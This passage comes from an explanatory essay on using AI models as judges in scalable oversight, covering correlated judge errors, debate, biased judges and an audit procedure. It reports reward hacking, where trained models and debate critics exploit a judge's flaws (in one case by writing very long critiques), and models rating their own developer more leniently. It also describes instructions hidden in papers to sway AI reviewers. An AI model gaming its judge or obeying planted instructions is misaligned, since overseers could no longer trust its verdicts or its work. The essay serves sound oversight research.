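where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' usual failure rates on questions of that difficulty. If each fails 10% of the time, independent models should fail together on 10 of 1,000 questions. If they fail together on 60, something connects them. A second measure checks whether they choose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would predict.

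Among 18 models from six families, both measures showed dependence within and across families, including between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more a judge depended on another model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers was, with a correlation of about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and 0.45 on mathematics problems. Part of the correlation may have a simpler cause, since a weak model gives a judge more wrong answers to approve and has more chances to fail alongside it.

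Kuai and colleagues also used the measures to reduce the influence of dependent judges in a panel of three. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a majority vote to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so accounting for dependence added almost nothing. A panel of three leaves little room for improvement, and a larger one might benefit more.

The method can miss secondhand verdicts that all the models share, because it uses the other models' answers to estimate how hard a question is and how tempting each wrong option is. If every model has absorbed the same popular error, the question looks hard and the measures barely change. They detect what two models share beyond what all models share, but a widespread opinion in the training text would affect all of them. Estimating the difficulty from the answers of people who haven't encountered the error would help.

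Even with a good measure, researchers can't tell from shared mistakes alone what caused them, as Kuai and colleagues acknowledge. Two judges may approve the same broken proof because both remember that it is famous or because the gap is easy to miss. To separate these explanations, a researcher could repeat the earlier test of famous and unfamiliar arguments with both judges, using proofs as the arguments. If the judges miss the same kind of error only in the famous proofs, the likely source is what people have said about those proofs. If they miss it in the unfamiliar proofs too, they probably share a weakness in how they read proofs, and a panel that includes both will have that weakness even on work that nobody has discussed.

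## What follows for models that oversee other models?

AI systems increasingly do work that people can't check unaided, so developers have other models check it. Scalable oversight is the search for reliable ways to do this. In reinforcement learning, a judge model's verdict can serve as the reward. In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge, which decides which one is right. In automated research, a judge reviews papers written by AI agents, and developers use its scores to select papers or compare systems.

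A judge that relies on reputation when reviewing a paper misjudges that one paper, but relying on it in training can change how another model behaves from then on.

### From the judge's verdict to the trained model

Suppose a judge rewards summaries of medical evidence. Most people who have written about a drug think it works, but the best trials show that it doesn't. The judge gives an 8 to summaries with the familiar conclusion and a 5 to correct ones. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model learns to supply the familiar conclusion. The judge's agreement with the trained model is then not independent evidence that the conclusion is correct.

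Researchers have observed parts of this process. The whole sequence, starting from a judge that relies on reputation, is an inference.

Evidence on whether model judges favor familiar work is mixed. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which judges preferred text that was easy for them to predict, regardless of who wrote it. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), open-weight models reviewed conference papers and gave slightly higher scores to more conventional ones (correlations of about 0.05 to 0.15), while human reviewers gave those papers lower scores (−0.13). But *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search for biases and found that some judges overvalue novelty. In *PRISM* (2026), one AI reviewing system called the work novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers.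 A developer therefore has to test each judge for a preference for familiar or novel work.

The evidence that models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes is much better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. A stronger judge doesn't necessarily prevent this. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small Llama model can learn patterns that much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, favor.

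Which mistake a model exploits first depends on the model as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict it from

exposure = (how often the model produces a pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

Suppose a model uses one empty phrase in 2% of its answers and another in 0.5%, and the judge accepts the first 60% of the time and the second 90%. With 256 answers per training step, the common phrase earns about three rewards per step and the rare one about one, so the model should exploit the common phrase first. In the main experiments, models exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. All 12 runs used hard problems, on which the model rarely found the right answer.

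These models were small, and the researchers had first trained them to produce the patterns. But if the same rule holds for opinions, models will quickly find the flaw in a judge that wrongly accepts familiar conclusions, because a model trained on human writing produces those conclusions most readily.

### When correct answers earn nothing

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the closest evidence on what happens to correct work when a judge marks it down. Yue and Vance trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

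Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states. The judge, which the researchers had set to accept only answers it rated as almost certain, rejected 11 of the 12. Correct answers of this kind therefore earned about 0.08 on average, far less than declining to answer. After training, Llama declined to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire, although it had not been trained on any of these questions. It still named nearly all present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had declined.

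To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama declined to answer 5% of the questions about former capitals when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The usual measures, accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know", didn't show the loss. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

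When a judge accepted an individual wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question but seldom made similar mistakes on new ones. Correct verdicts didn't carry over much either. Even graders that knew the right answers corrected only about one additional answer in a hundred on new questions.

If the experiment's result carries over to reputation, undeserved praise for one famous paper would do little lasting damage, but a judge that marks down a whole kind of work, such as replications or papers from an unfashionable field, could train a model to stop producing it. This is a guess, because the experiment used short factual answers, and its rejections came from a strict threshold and had no known connection to reputation. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) considers how AI-written research and AI review might reinforce each other. It treats the effect on exploratory work as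 unmeasured, because nobody has yet observed research strategies and their rewards together under different kinds of review.

### A judge that passes the public test

Developers usually test a judge on public items before they rely on it. In an invented example, a judge is right on 85% of items that people have discussed and on 58% of fresh ones, where guessing would be right on 50%. If a share f of the items is fresh, its accuracy in percent is

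accuracy = 85 − 27·f

| Where the judge works | Share of fresh items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | 0% | 85% |
| Mixed work | 50% | 71.5% |
| New research | 90% | 60.7% |

A developer who sees 85% on the public test would probably trust this judge, but it scores about 61% where nine in ten items are fresh. Public tests tend to contain discussed items because establishing the right verdicts takes time, and people discuss the items in the meantime. Oversight is needed most where there is little or no discussion, for instance when a model has produced a proof or experiment that no person has examined.

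With 30 fresh items, the margin of error on the 58% is about 18 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from guessing. That takes about 150 items.

A real case looks better than the invented one. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes machine learning papers and a model that reviews them. They first tested the reviewer on ICLR decisions, measuring its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers. This was 69% for years before the reviewer's training cutoff and 66% for the year after, so memory of the decisions can't have contributed much.

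The 66% also matches the figure for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, but the errors were very different. The model accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. It rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, compared with 52% for the human reviewers. Accepting too many papers is probably the more dangerous error for a judge that decides which AI-written papers to trust.

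All of these test papers had human authors. Yamada and colleagues then used the reviewer to show that newer models write better papers, which assumes that it judges machine-written papers equally well. *LitReview Arena* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones, but an LLM judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's 2490. The judge agreed moderately with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55) and did worse on whether its claims had support. A model can learn from existing discussion which papers people expect a review to cover, but it has to check the support for a new claim itself.

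### Judges that can't answer the question themselves

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested judges on questions that they could or couldn't answer. Experts marked 1,200 answers to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. The judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. They had either no reference answer, their own answer as the reference, or one written by an expert. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

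| | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without help, GPT-4o judged well mainly on questions it could answer. Its own wrong answers made it a worse judge, presumably because it preferred answers that matched them. When it was given the expert's answer, it judged almost as well on questions it couldn't answer as on questions it could.

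The reference had to be right, though. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average agreement of five judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one into which people had introduced a mistake. Such mistakes are easy to miss. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for a widely used benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

A remembered consensus may work much like a reference answer. If it is right, even a weak judge can give good verdicts by comparing new work with it, but if it is slightly wrong, the judge may do worse than one that remembers nothing. Krumdick and colleagues didn't test remembered opinions, and the models they used as judges are now old. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that newer judges, including GPT-5.2, also miss faults in solutions to problems they can't solve themselves.

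### Debate with a weak judge

Debate could help a judge that can't find a flaw by itself, because a more capable model can point it out. The judge then only has to check the criticism.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles, using five pairs that each matched a stronger model with a weaker judge. In the baseline, the stronger model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate, a second copy of the model also criticized the solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and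 the judge mostly took the critic's word and checked much less. Such a judge resembles the followers in Goldman's argument, whose agreement adds no evidence.

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. With a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. The critic helped more by keeping accuracy near its peak for much longer. But it also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but limits that short can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

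If a judge has absorbed a wrong opinion, a debate has to overcome it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two models raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

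Debate had mixed effects on model judges. When the prompt gave them a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. However, the models may have been following an instruction to believe something, which differs from holding an opinion learned in training. Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%.

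Discussion among judges can also create a kind of reputation within the panel. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, made up of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion helped only the mixed panels.

Some judges may do better if the models work together instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

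### Questions about AI, and text meant to sway models

Developers may want a judge model to assess whether a company's safety measures are adequate or whether an experiment shows that a model is dangerous. The report it assesses may be new, but the judge's training text contains many opinions about AI and the companies that build it. One of those companies probably built the judge, too.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discuss their own company's controversies more positively than other models do, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked models how likely an "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, in prompts that mentioned an investment in a particular company. Three Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their developer.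 Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

Neither result shows whether the bias came from the training text, later training, or a deliberate choice by the developer. Both studies tested answers to questions, so we can only infer that the same models would judge their developer's safety work leniently. Swapping only the company's name in a safety report would test this directly.

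People can also write text to influence a model's verdict. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites 2025 research on attacks in which papers submitted for peer review contain instructions aimed at AI reviewers. Its own experiment found that current models were still susceptible. These instructions work while the model reads the paper, so developers can reduce the risk by giving the model only the text a human reader would see.

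Opinions planted on websites would be harder to remove, because they could enter the training text long before anyone uses the judge. But the earlier experiments used tens of thousands of invented documents for a single false claim. Someone who posts reviews online can't control how much of a model's training text those reviews make up, and no one knows how many it would take to change a judge's verdict on a paper. A judge that searches the web is more exposed, since one planted page could end up in its prompt.

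### Two replies

One reply is that deferring to people's opinions is often sensible. If reviewers are right about 85% of discussed papers and the judge's own assessments are right 58% of the time, a judge that ignores the reviewers makes many more mistakes than one that defers to them. The results with reference answers support this reply, as long as the consensus is accurate.

The reply is weaker for training, where average accuracy matters less. If a consensus is right on 85% of questions, a model can still earn rewards for wrong answers on the other 15%, and training will tend to find those questions. It would also help if the developer put the reviews in the prompt, so that anyone could see what the verdict relies on and compare it with the verdict the judge gives without them.

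Another reply is that the judge can assess difficult work in parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a method that builds the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones. A judge that can't assess a long proof might still check each lemma, and checking whether a number in the text matches the table requires no opinion about the paper.

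Breaking a question into parts works only if the parts together settle it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* examined models that reached correct answers to science problems by shortcuts, such as narrowing in on a number by repeated trial when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Each step of such a solution can be correct. The researchers tried using a program that checks individual steps to find these shortcuts, but only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. The value of a research plan is also hard to divide into parts, which may be one reason models that rate philosophical arguments well did little better than chance on research proposals.

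### An audit before the judge is used

Suppose a team wants a model to judge reports by AI research agents. The team can combine the earlier tests into an audit, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

1. **Recall probe.** The team asks for a verdict on each test item from its title alone, with "unknown" as an option and invented titles as a baseline. It then reports all later results separately for items that the judge recalls.

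2. **Blinding.** The team removes authors, institutions, dates, earlier scores and hidden text, and compares the verdicts with those on the full versions. If they differ, the judge should normally see only the blinded version.

3. **Label swap.** The team puts randomly chosen names on the same blinded items, including the name of the judge's own developer. It looks at single items as well as the average.

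4. **Altered items.** The team introduces the same kinds of serious error into well-known and unfamiliar items, and makes harmless edits for comparison. The score itself should fall for the errors, and by as much for the well-known items as for the unfamiliar ones.

5. **Matched fresh items.** Experts who don't know how people received the discussed items choose fresh ones of similar difficulty and establish the right verdicts. The team needs at least 150 fresh items, and more if it wants to compare different kinds of work. It counts wrongful rejections separately for each kind, because a good average can hide a kind that the judge almost always rejects.

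6. **Decision.** The team estimates how many of the items in actual use will be fresh. If the judge scores 85% on discussed items and 58% on fresh ones, and the team needs 75%, the formula allows at most 37% fresh items. The judge would then be unsuitable for approving new research on its own.

For a judge in a debate, Elasky and colleagues recommend also checking whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

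A judge that provides training rewards needs the most scrutiny, because training will push the model towards answers that the judge wrongly rewards. Before training, the team can estimate how open each known flaw in the judge is to exploitation. During training, it can track the model's accuracy on a separate set of problems with known answers and stop if the reward rises while accuracy falls. Afterwards, it should check, for each kind of question, whether the model has stopped giving correct answers that it gave before training.

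The team can sometimes do without a judge. Yue and Vance also trained models to give the answer that most of their own earlier attempts agreed on, and to say "I don't know" when the attempts disagreed. On average this worked about as well as training with an answer key, and the models still named about nine in ten of the former capitals they had known. But the method teaches a model when to answer, and can't correct an error that most of the model's attempts share.

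The team should repeat the audit whenever it switches to a new version of the judge, since two releases of the same model can accept very different shares of the same papers. A judge that does poorly on fresh items may still help decide which reports people read first, as long as they also read a random sample of the reports it ranked low.
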